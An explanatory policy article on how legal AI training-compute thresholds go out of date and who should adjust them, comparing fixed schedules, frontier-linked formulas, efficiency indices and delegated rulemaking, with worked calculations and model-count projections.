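# Who adjusts AI compute thresholds: fixed formulas, expert bodies or delegated rulemaking

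## What a compute threshold is and why its number goes out of date

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law attaches a duty, a presumption or a limit to an AI model. Governments began using such thresholds in October 2023, when a US executive order, since revoked, imposed reporting duties on developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). In 2024 the European Union's AI Act set a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk". According to Michelle Lopes Maldonado's survey *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), by August 2026 the 10^26 figure was used in statutes in California, New York and Illinois and in a draft bill in the US House of Representatives.

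Crossing one of these thresholds triggers duties such as reporting or testing but does not forbid training. A cap would forbid training above a set amount of compute, or require permission for it. Either way, the law contains a fixed number, while the technology it describes changes within months. Drafters therefore also have to decide who may change the number, by what procedure and within what limits.

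### Counting the operations in a training run

An AI language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer uses the model to predict the next word in a text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. These calculations are mostly multiplication and addition. One arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations used in training.

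FLOP here is a quantity of computation, not a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

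Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate its training compute. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Two of the six go into making the prediction and about four into working out the correction. (Some models use only part of their parameters on each token, and then only the active ones count.) Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

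6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the most widely used public database of such estimates, lists the same figure. It equals the computation 200,000 A100 chips would do in a week at their full rated speed, which chips do not reach in real training runs. The model's training compute is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half of the American one.

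There is less agreement on what counts as training than on the arithmetic. Developers first "pretrain" a model on a mass of text and then refine it, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run, whereas the recitals of the EU act also include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler advised leaving out the later stages, partly because they usually came to about 1% of pretraining compute, and to 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. That advice was reasonable in 2024 but is now outdated. According to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on scaling up the later stages on a smaller model. An official who can change the counting rule can therefore change which models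 a threshold covers without changing the number.

### Why laws use the measure, and where it fails

Compute thresholds are attractive mostly for practical reasons. A developer can calculate training compute from its plans, so a regulator can learn about a model before training starts. Outsiders can also check the figure, since a cloud company knows how much computing it rented out and can report that without seeing the model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms that can't afford to reach it.

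Training compute is also linked to capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's error in predicting text. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, though particular abilities can appear suddenly. Nobody in this literature treats the link as strong enough to determine what a developer must do about a given model. Heim and Koessler want to use compute as an initial filter, then test the model itself to decide which safeguards apply. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without some cheap filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which would hurt start-ups most. The obvious substitutes, such as the number of users, are known only after release.

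Training compute fails as a proxy for risk in some well-understood ways, so two models with the same abilities can end up under different rules. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute, according to Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If a law counts only the small model's own training, that model can fall far below a threshold that the large one crossed. Training compute also leaves out inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Reasoning models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they reply, so much of their computation happens outside training, as Maldonado points out.

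Incentives make this worse over time. Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* contrasts compute with the size tests in US banking law. Banks generally want to grow, so a size test fits their incentives. But compute is a cost, so AI developers would try to get the same result with less of it even if no law existed.

Other technical measures also have gaps. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a model's prediction error right after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but noted that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

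### Too many models above the line

When the US executive order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, no model on the market had reached it. The first to do so in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the lower European threshold of 10^25, and another 22 that it believes are below it but cannot rule out. The list runs only to about the middle of 2025, so the number today must be higher. The count is also uncertain, because Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores where developers disclose too little. When it tested this method on models of known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, which is enough to move many models across the threshold.

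The main projection for the years ahead is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It projects each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs, then assumes that the other models are distributed below that maximum in the pattern seen since 2010. In its median projection, about 30 notable models exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its alternative scenarios range from 10 to 80 models for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

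Epoch AI counts a model and its later refinements once, so a law that treats each released variant as a separate model would cover more models than Epoch AI's count includes. In May 2025, Epoch AI concluded that a regulator must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. At that time, it was natural to assume that the most capable models would continue to be the ones trained with the most compute.

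### Capable models below the line

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the clearest evidence so far against that assumption in a post on X on 4 December 2026. He wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, adds that he thinks outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that relying on 10^26 alone could miss capable models. The threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has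 recommended 10^25.

McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, which closes one possible loophole. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still lie above the line. Even on that reading, a threshold meant to cover the leading developers' strongest systems now misses some of them. Epoch AI's projection of 30 models by the start of 2027 also begins to look high, since it depends on leading developers training ever larger models.

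### How fast the number drifts

Two rates determine how quickly a threshold goes out of date. The better measured one is the growth in compute used for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used for frontier language models (the five with the most training compute at any time) has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for 2010 to May 2024, was 4× to 5× a year, so the figure has been fairly stable. It is less certain for the past year or so because laboratories keep their compute secret. The largest run that Epoch AI describes as known is still xAI's Grok 4, from the summer of 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

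Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to pin down. The rate in question is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls each year. Published estimates disagree widely:

- *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about 3× a year, by tracking what it costs to run open models of a given ability and dividing out the fall in hardware prices.
- *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a range of 2× to 6×, from a 2024 study.
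- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, finds about 6×, with a range from 1× (no progress at all) to 50×.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far, and gets the 60× of its title.

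Ho's essay reviews this literature and explains why the estimates vary. The studies are observational, and for many models the training compute is itself a guess. Benchmarks saturate before they can show a long trend. Some of the statistical methods assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date, which is false and could make the result wrong by almost a factor of ten. The gains may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer model designs in small experiments and found that the newer design's advantage grew with the size of the run, from about 6× at 10^15 FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10^16. The paper extrapolates across five orders of magnitude to reach large runs, but if the pattern holds there, no single efficiency rate is right for all models.

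Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He says it might change from one day to the next. It still seems the most sensible figure to plan with, because it includes post-training, which the older estimates mostly leave out, and because its range reflects how uncertain the evidence is. If anything, recent data suggest a higher figure. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written with Tom Cunningham for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. However, larger training runs also lower loss, so better methods may explain only part of the change.

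Drift is the factor by which a threshold has moved away from its target since someone last set it. The table shows how drift compounds at the two rates.

| What changes | Rate per year | Drift after six months | Drift after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs (Epoch AI) | 5× (4× to 6×) | 2.2× (2× to 2.4×) | 25× (16× to 36×) |
| Fall in compute needed for a fixed capability (Ho) | 10× (2× to 50×) | 3.2× (1.4× to 7×) | 100× (4× to 2,500×) |

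The two kinds of drift require opposite corrections. After two years without an update, a threshold meant to single out the few largest training runs is about 25 times too low. One meant to mark a level of capability is about 100 times too high, though the true factor could be as low as 4 or as high as 2,500.

### Who can change the number, and how to judge them

A compute threshold can be changed in four ways. The legislature can amend the statute, which is the only option if the law provides no other. A formula can set each new threshold automatically from a date or published data, without a decision by an official. An executive body can change the number by binding rule if the legislature has delegated that power to it, as the EU has done for the European Commission. An expert body, meaning a panel, board or technical agency chosen for its knowledge, can advise on the number, approve it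 or set it. Laws often combine these methods, and some provide for none of them. Maldonado notes that California's law requires only a yearly reassessment.

Three tests help in choosing among ways of adjusting a threshold. One is speed, meaning how long it takes for a new number to bind developers after evidence shows the old one is wrong. At the central rates above, during a procedure that takes a year, the largest training runs grow fivefold and the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold.

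Predictability is how well a developer can tell, when it commits money to a training run, which threshold will apply once the model is finished. A run takes months and preparing for it takes longer, so a threshold that can change at short notice burdens developers even if it never changes.

Resistance to capture is how hard it is for the regulated firms, or any other organised group, to steer the decision towards their own interests. A developer may want a threshold high enough to escape it, but an established firm may accept a low one that burdens its rivals. A further difficulty with compute is that the regulated firms hold the evidence. Until McCandlish's post, outsiders were estimating Anthropic's training compute from benchmark scores and remarks about cost, and any updater working from public data would have had to do the same.

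## Deciding what an update should hold constant

Nobody can judge a change to a compute threshold unless the law states what the threshold is for. Even an updater that is fast, predictable and independent of industry can move it the wrong way. Suppose a law starts at 10^26 FLOP and an agency raises the number to 10^27 two years later. The agency has done roughly what legislators asked if they wanted reports on the few largest training runs in the world, but it has made the law worse if they wanted reports on every model that could help with a serious cyberattack, because by then developers can build such models with much less compute.

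*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates the problem of relying on proxies in rules with an example from the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule against vehicles in a park. "Vehicle" is a proxy for a purpose that the rule doesn't state. If the purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the rule covers too much, since many vehicles don't run on diesel. If it is to prevent loud music, the rule covers too little, since people can bring speakers without a car. Training compute is also a proxy, and its link to any given purpose changes every year.

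### Four possible targets

The target of an update is what should stay constant when the threshold changes. Proposals for compute thresholds rely on at least four different targets, which are usually implicit.

An update can hold constant a level of capability or risk. The threshold is then the amount of training compute at which models reach a stated ability, such as giving real help to a person who wants to make a biological weapon. The threshold falls when that ability takes less compute. This approach suits laws against a particular danger, including any law that forbids training. The law should specify whether it means capability or risk, because a model of constant ability becomes less dangerous if defences improve.

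A law can instead keep the threshold at a fixed distance from the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest training run. That suits reporting and testing duties, which are meant to give governments early notice of new abilities. Heim and Koessler distinguish three kinds of threshold: those above the frontier, which cover only models larger than any yet trained, those at the frontier, and those below it, which add a margin of safety. The American threshold of 10^26 started above the frontier in 2023. It is now below the frontier, though nobody has changed it, because the largest publicly known run is about five times that size.

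"Frontier" in that paragraph means the models with the most training compute, but it can also mean the most capable models. Sam McCandlish's post about Anthropic suggests that the two are no longer always the same. If the most capable models stop using more compute each year, a threshold that follows them should stop rising too.

A third possibility is to fix the number of regulated developers, setting the threshold so that, say, ten are above it. This suits licensing or inspection, where officials with limited staff examine each case. The results are close to those of keeping the threshold a fixed distance from the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest run would catch a fairly stable 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. In Epoch AI's data, however, the number of models within that distance has grown by 11% a year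 since 2010, and its scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56. Both sources count models rather than developers, and one developer can release several models.

Finally, an update can hold the compliance burden constant. The simplest version exempts anyone who spends less than a fixed sum on training. As chips improve, that sum buys more operations, so the compute threshold rises. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 operations would rise to about 2.2 × 10^26 after two years. This target suits broad duties, such as documentation, that cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one. It also has political support. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher European threshold to ease the burden on local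 firms.

European law mixes these aims. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* empowers the Commission to amend the threshold so that it reflects the state of the art, which points to the frontier. Under *Recital 111*, thresholds should be strong predictors of capability and systemic risk. Heim and Koessler favour the frontier reading because the act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and gives no date for the comparison, as it would have if legislators had meant the models of 2024. Their argument is good, but it is an inference, and an official who preferred the recital could defend a very different number. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

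Even careful drafting can leave two targets in place. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), a set of comments for Californian policymakers, includes sample wording that would confine updates to the most advanced models in some domain "or" those that substantially increase a named risk. Because the "or" covers both groups, the threshold has to be set at the lower of the two compute levels, which after a few years will almost certainly be the one for risk.

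### Reasons to lower the number and reasons to raise it

Heim and Koessler give the fullest list of reasons to move a threshold. Their main reason to lower it is algorithmic efficiency. If the same capability takes less compute each year, the threshold has to fall to keep matching that capability.

The direction of that change is much better established than its rate, and the right rate may depend on where the threshold is. If efficiency gains grow with the size of the run, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, a regulator who divides the threshold by the same factor every year will eventually set it too low. But Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, because capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Small runs may benefit from better data too.

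Heim and Koessler call the efficiency rate an upper limit on how fast a risk-based threshold should fall, because other developments may offset efficiency gains. That seems too strong, since they grant in the same passage that malicious actors could become more numerous or more capable. A weaker model would then pose the same risk, and the threshold should fall faster than the efficiency rate.

Their first reason to raise a threshold is better knowledge. Regulators cover some models only because those models might be dangerous, and can exempt them if tests show they are not. Anthropic, however, has moved in the opposite direction, from supporting 10^26 as a starting point to recommending 10^25. New knowledge also justifies only a single correction when it arrives, rather than an increase every year.

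The next reason is that a given capability may become less worrying as society adapts. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how this could happen. Falling training costs have an access effect, because more people can afford a given level of performance. In the paper's example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs also have a performance effect, because everyone can get a better model for the same money. Since this includes the biggest spenders, they tend to reach a dangerous capability first, which gives society some time to prepare before it spreads. For instance, the leaders' models can be used to find software flaws before others exploit them with weaker models.

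That time may be short, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year. A year may be enough to patch much software, but it is very little time to develop defences against a new pathogen, and Pilz and colleagues themselves warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. Adaptation is a good reason to raise a threshold if someone can point to a defence that now exists, but the passage of time alone is not enough.

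The last reason is that regulators can attend to only so many models. The forecast growth in covered models makes this a real problem, but a limited budget is not evidence of how dangerous the models are. Heim and Koessler concede that raising the threshold for this reason means accepting more risk. Regulators could reduce their work in other ways. Arnold and Bernardo suggest lighter duties for some developers, and exemptions for models that have been in use for months without adding to the risk in question.

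Cheaper training can be a reason to lower the threshold or to raise it. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They also bring capable models within reach of start-ups and academics, which is a reason to raise it and spare them. Better chips are a reason only to raise it, since they make operations cheaper without changing how many a capability requires. The EU act names both developments as grounds for an update but doesn't specify whether either should raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler describe the efficiency problem as a possible regulatory dilemma. Choosing a target resolves most of it, because the threshold falls if the law is about a capability and rises if it is about burdens.

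### How far apart the targets end up

A small calculation shows how much depends on the choice. Start at 10^26 FLOP and assume, purely for illustration, that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After two years:

Fixed distance from the largest runs: 10^26 × 4² = 1.6 × 10^27

Fixed capability: 10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

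The two numbers differ by a factor of 144, which is (4 × 3)². Each further year without a decision multiplies the gap by 12. The table repeats the calculation with two current estimates, Epoch AI's growth rate for the largest runs and Ho's best guess for efficiency.

| After two years, starting from 10^26 | Illustrative assumptions (4× and 3×) | Current estimates (5× and 10×) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance from the largest runs | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
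| Fixed capability | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Gap | 144× | 2,500× |

The gap in the last column is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an efficiency range of 2× to 6× a year, which would put the gap between 100 and 900 with the same growth in training runs. Combining the lowest ends of Epoch AI's and Ho's ranges gives 64, and combining the highest ends gives 90,000. Even 64 is far larger than the much-debated tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds. Drafters with limited time should work on the target before they argue about rates.

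The thresholds would also cover very different numbers of models. A threshold of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP is well above the largest publicly known training run, which used about 5 × 10^26. A threshold of 10^24 would cover many existing models, since 50 to 100 had already passed it by the middle of 2025, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

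### Why a trigger can rise and a cap has to fall

A threshold that triggers reporting or testing duties can reasonably rise with the largest training runs. These duties mainly give the government information, and it learns most from models unlike any it has seen. If the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first, as Pilz and colleagues argue, watching them gives early warning of what other developers will have later. This argument is weaker to the extent that the most capable models are not the largest.

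Developers close behind the leader gain from this arrangement. Suppose the trigger is set at a fifth of the largest run. If the leader trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP this year, the trigger is 10^26 and the leader has to report and test. At the current central estimates, the trigger rises to 5 × 10^26 within a year, while the compute needed to match the leader's model falls to 5 × 10^25. A follower with equally good methods can then build the same model with a tenth of the trigger compute and not have to report or test it. By training just below the trigger, it could build a considerably more capable model and still be exempt.

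Legislators can defend that outcome if the government used the year to learn what the model could do and to prepare for its spread. Leaders also keep some methods secret, which gives everyone more time. But the followers may be less careful than the leader, and the law stops covering them just as the capability spreads. The European power to designate individual models below the threshold helps only in part, because it applies to models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced ones, and a copy of last year's best model may no longer qualify.

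A cap meant to stop anyone from training a model with some dangerous capability fails as soon as one developer can reach that capability below the cap. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that the threshold must come down when dangerous models become trainable below it. Barnett adds that such training will eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were ever enough.

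The most detailed design for a cap is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards. Like Barnett, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They would rather limit capability itself, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so they use compute as a proxy. They set the cap below the compute used to train some existing models, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to leave a buffer against better methods. They cite as precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

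The buffer would not last long by itself. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, a run at the 10^24 cap would after two years match what a 10^26 run achieves at the start. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and Barnett thinks governments would need some such restriction to hold AI back for more than a few months. Monitoring runs between 10^22 and 10^24 is partly a way to notice progress that happens despite the restriction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a mechanism for pausing AI development, would use capability tests for a similar purpose. The paper proposes using them to recalibrate the compute limit over time, but not as the limit itself, because they can't cover every risk.

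The regulator also needs a different efficiency estimate for a cap, because a cap has to hold against the most efficient developer, not one progressing at the typical rate. MIRI's estimate comes closer because it follows the most efficient models. Its median is about 16× a year, and its headline figure is 60×. But those rates come from years when training runs were growing quickly. If efficiency gains depend on larger runs, a cap that stops this growth would also slow the efficiency gains that weaken the cap. Nobody has tested this, so a regulator would be unwise to rely on it.

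For developers behind the leader, a falling cap is much harsher than a rising trigger. The draft treaty lets existing models keep running, so a company that trained a large model before the treaty took effect can keep using it, while a rival a year behind may never build its equal. A separate limit of 10^23 on further training stops the leader from improving its model very much. The follower's permitted runs also shrink, because the cap falls as the best methods anywhere improve. A company planning a lawful run of 8 × 10^23 could find the cap at 10^23 a year later, even if its own methods had not improved. At the central estimate, a cap of 10^24 would fall to 10^22 after two years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can finish a run of that size in around a week.

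## Writing a formula that moves the threshold automatically

Legislators who have chosen a target can write the update into the statute as a formula. Officials then have little to decide when an update is due, so it happens quickly and lobbyists have less opportunity to influence it. But legislators must foresee what could go wrong, because nobody reviews the result before it becomes binding.

### Two formulas already in force

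US merger law has used a formula for about twenty years. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait before completing it. Congress amended the law in 2000 so that the size thresholds follow gross national product, a measure of the country's total output:

T = T₀ × (G ÷ G₀)

Here T is the new threshold, T₀ the original one, G the latest output figure and G₀ the figure for the base year. The Federal Trade Commission's yearly notice, *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026), puts the original $50 million threshold at $133.9 million. The commission multiplies every size threshold in the merger test by the same factor, about 2.68, and the new numbers take effect 30 days after publication. The law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026), gives the 2025 figure as $126.4 million, so the latest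 increase was about 6%. Congress tied the filing fees to consumer prices instead.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, applies its strictest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. If the population moves by 5% or more from its 2020 level, the European Commission must reset the threshold to 10% of the new population, rounded to a whole million. The Commission still has to adopt the change through a delegated act, but it can't choose the size of the change. The EU had about 447 million people in 2020 and has about 450 million now, so the threshold hasn't changed.

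Both formulas work partly because the regulated companies can't noticeably shift the index, which is US output for mergers and Europe's population for platforms. Both indexes also move slowly. The merger thresholds took about two decades to grow by a factor of 2.7. At Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year, the largest AI training runs grow that much in about seven months, and they would set off a 5% trigger like the European one every 11 days. The companies that the compute threshold regulates also own the data on those runs.

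### Five formulas for compute

The table gives five formulas that a compute law could use. T is again the new threshold, and T₀ is the starting threshold. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download.

| Formula | In words | Data needed | Who holds the data | Who computes the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = T₀ × g^t | The starting threshold, multiplied by a growth factor g for each of t years | The date | Everyone | The legislature, in advance |
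| T = f × C₁ | A fixed fraction f of the largest known run, C₁ | The training compute of one run | Its developer and, in part, its cloud provider | The regulator, from confidential reports or public estimates |
| T = D_N | The largest run of the developer in Nth place | The largest run of each leading developer, and who owns whom | The developers | The regulator, from confidential reports |
| T = T₀ ÷ E | The starting threshold, divided by an efficiency index E that begins at 1 | Training compute and test scores of many models over several years | Developers hold the compute figures; many test scores are public | A statistical agency or research institute |
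| T = max(T₀, W) | The starting threshold or, if higher, the compute W needed to match the strongest open-weight model | Test scores of open-weight models and an estimate of W | Scores are mostly public; W has to be estimated | A technical agency |

The right choice depends on the target. For example, only the efficiency index is designed to hold a capability constant, so the other four are of little use for a cap.

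### A schedule of dates

A schedule is the easiest formula to apply because a developer can calculate the threshold for any future date. If the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fivefold each year, it will be 5 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP after two.

The danger is that AI development departs from the schedule. If legislators had adopted this schedule in the summer of 2025, the threshold would now be close to 10^27. That is twice the compute of the largest publicly known training run, xAI's Grok 4, so the law would cover no publicly known model. Even if the threshold rose by only 4× a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range for growth, it would by now have passed Grok 4.

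The US Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export-control rule usually called the AI Diffusion rule, set a schedule for raising a closely related kind of limit. It limited how much AI computing power certain approved companies could install in a given foreign country, measured by the combined speed of the chips rather than the operations in a training run. The limits rose every quarter, from the equivalent of about 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security estimated how large a cluster of chips the most advanced models would need and set the limits about 12 months behind that. It said the three-year schedule was meant to give industry predictability. It declined to set numbers beyond 2027 because the industry was changing, and planned to review the limits each year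 with three other departments.

An end date of that kind is sensible for a training threshold too, though three years is probably too long. The size of the steps also matters. If the threshold rises fivefold every January, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP could be above a threshold of 10^26 in December and below the new one of 5 × 10^26 a month later, which gives its developer a reason to delay the release. Quarterly increases of about 1.5× produce about the same annual growth, but developers gain much less by waiting.

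### Following the largest runs

A formula that sets the threshold at a fraction of the largest training run adjusts automatically when compute growth speeds up or slows down, but it also means that a single run determines the threshold for everyone.

Suppose five developers have each trained one model, with 5 × 10^26, 2 × 10^26, 8 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the law covers every model above one tenth of the largest run. The line is then 5 × 10^25, and three models are above it. Now a sixth developer trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The line jumps to 5 × 10^26 and the law no longer covers any of the earlier models, although none of them has become safer. (The former leader is exactly on the line, so a law that covered runs of "at least" a tenth would keep that one model.)

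Using the median of the three largest runs instead of the largest run makes the formula much steadier. Before the new run, the top three are 5 × 10^26, 2 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^25. Their median is 2 × 10^26, so the threshold, set at a tenth of the median, is 2 × 10^25, and four models are above it. After the new run, the top three are 5 × 10^27, 5 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^26. The median rises to 5 × 10^26 and the threshold to 5 × 10^25, and four models are again above it.

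| Run (FLOP) | Tenth of the largest, before | Tenth of the largest, after | Tenth of the median of three, before | Tenth of the median of three, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^27 (new) | – | Covered | – | Covered |
| 5 × 10^26 | Covered | Free | Covered | Covered |
| 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Free | Covered | Covered |
| 8 × 10^25 | Covered | Free | Covered | Covered |
| 3 × 10^25 | Free | Free | Covered | Free |
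| 9 × 10^24 | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| **Models covered** | **3** | **1** | **4** | **4** |

The median of the three largest runs is the second-largest run, so two outliers would still skew it. One developer could produce both by training two giant models, or by reporting two versions of the same model as separate runs. The formula should therefore count only each developer's largest run.

Outliers are a realistic worry. In the data that Kumar and Manning use in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the largest model accounted for about 78% of the year's training compute in 2018, 46% in 2020, and 15% in 2022.

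The law must also specify how long a training run stays in the formula. If the formula uses the largest run ever, the threshold can never fall, even if developers move to smaller models. Counting only runs from the last 12 months lets the threshold fall, but it can then cover models that were exempt when their developers trained them. A 12-month rule would already have dropped Grok 4, which is more than a year old, and outsiders don't know how large the largest run since then was.

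The third formula in the table sets the threshold at the size of the largest run by the developer in Nth place. If N is 3 in the original example, the threshold is 8 × 10^25 and the law covers three developers, provided it applies to runs of "at least" that size. This formula suits a regulator with staff for a fixed number of inspections. If the existing leader trains a new giant run, the threshold doesn't change. If a newcomer trains it, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 and the developer that was third is no longer covered.

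Regulating only the three top-ranked developers has several problems. A company could train large models in two subsidiaries, fill two of the three places and push a rival out of regulation, unless the law treats affiliated companies as one. If two of the top three merge, the fourth developer moves up and becomes regulated without having done anything. The regulator also needs reports from lower-ranked developers to know when one of them has moved into the top three. Most importantly, the ranking isn't based on danger, so the law covers three developers whether one company or twenty can build a hazardous model.

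### How many models a moving line would cover

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* provides the main forecast for thresholds linked to the largest run. Kumar and Manning imagine a regulator who notes the largest existing model at the start of each quarter. Any model trained that quarter is covered if it uses at least a tenth as much training compute as that model. The lag is useful because developers know the threshold in advance, and a sudden giant run can't move it until the next quarter.

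They project the world's total computing for AI, then divide it up. They project that the total grows about 4.1× a year, a weighted average of a 3.4× forecast and the 6.3× growth in their historical data, with the forecast weighted three times as heavily. They assign 40% of this computing to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Each year's largest model gets a randomly drawn share of the training total, from about 5% to 50%.

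They divide the rest using a pattern that held from 2017 to 2023, when models in each tenfold size range together received roughly ten times as much compute as those in the range below. Models within a factor of ten of the largest therefore take about 90% of all training compute. A program fills each size range with random models until that range's compute is used up, and repeats this 1,000 times. The table gives the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

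| Year | Above 10^25, total by year's end | Above 10^26, total by year's end | Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

In the median forecast, a narrower band of about a factor of three covers 6 to 8 models a year, and a wider band of about a factor of 30 covers 20 to 24.

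The difference between the columns is smaller than it looks, because the fixed thresholds count all models so far and the moving one counts only new models. Subtracting one year's median from the next year's gives roughly 34 new models above 10^26 in 2028, compared with 15 near the largest run. The fixed threshold still creates a larger workload that year, but it is about twice as large rather than five times.

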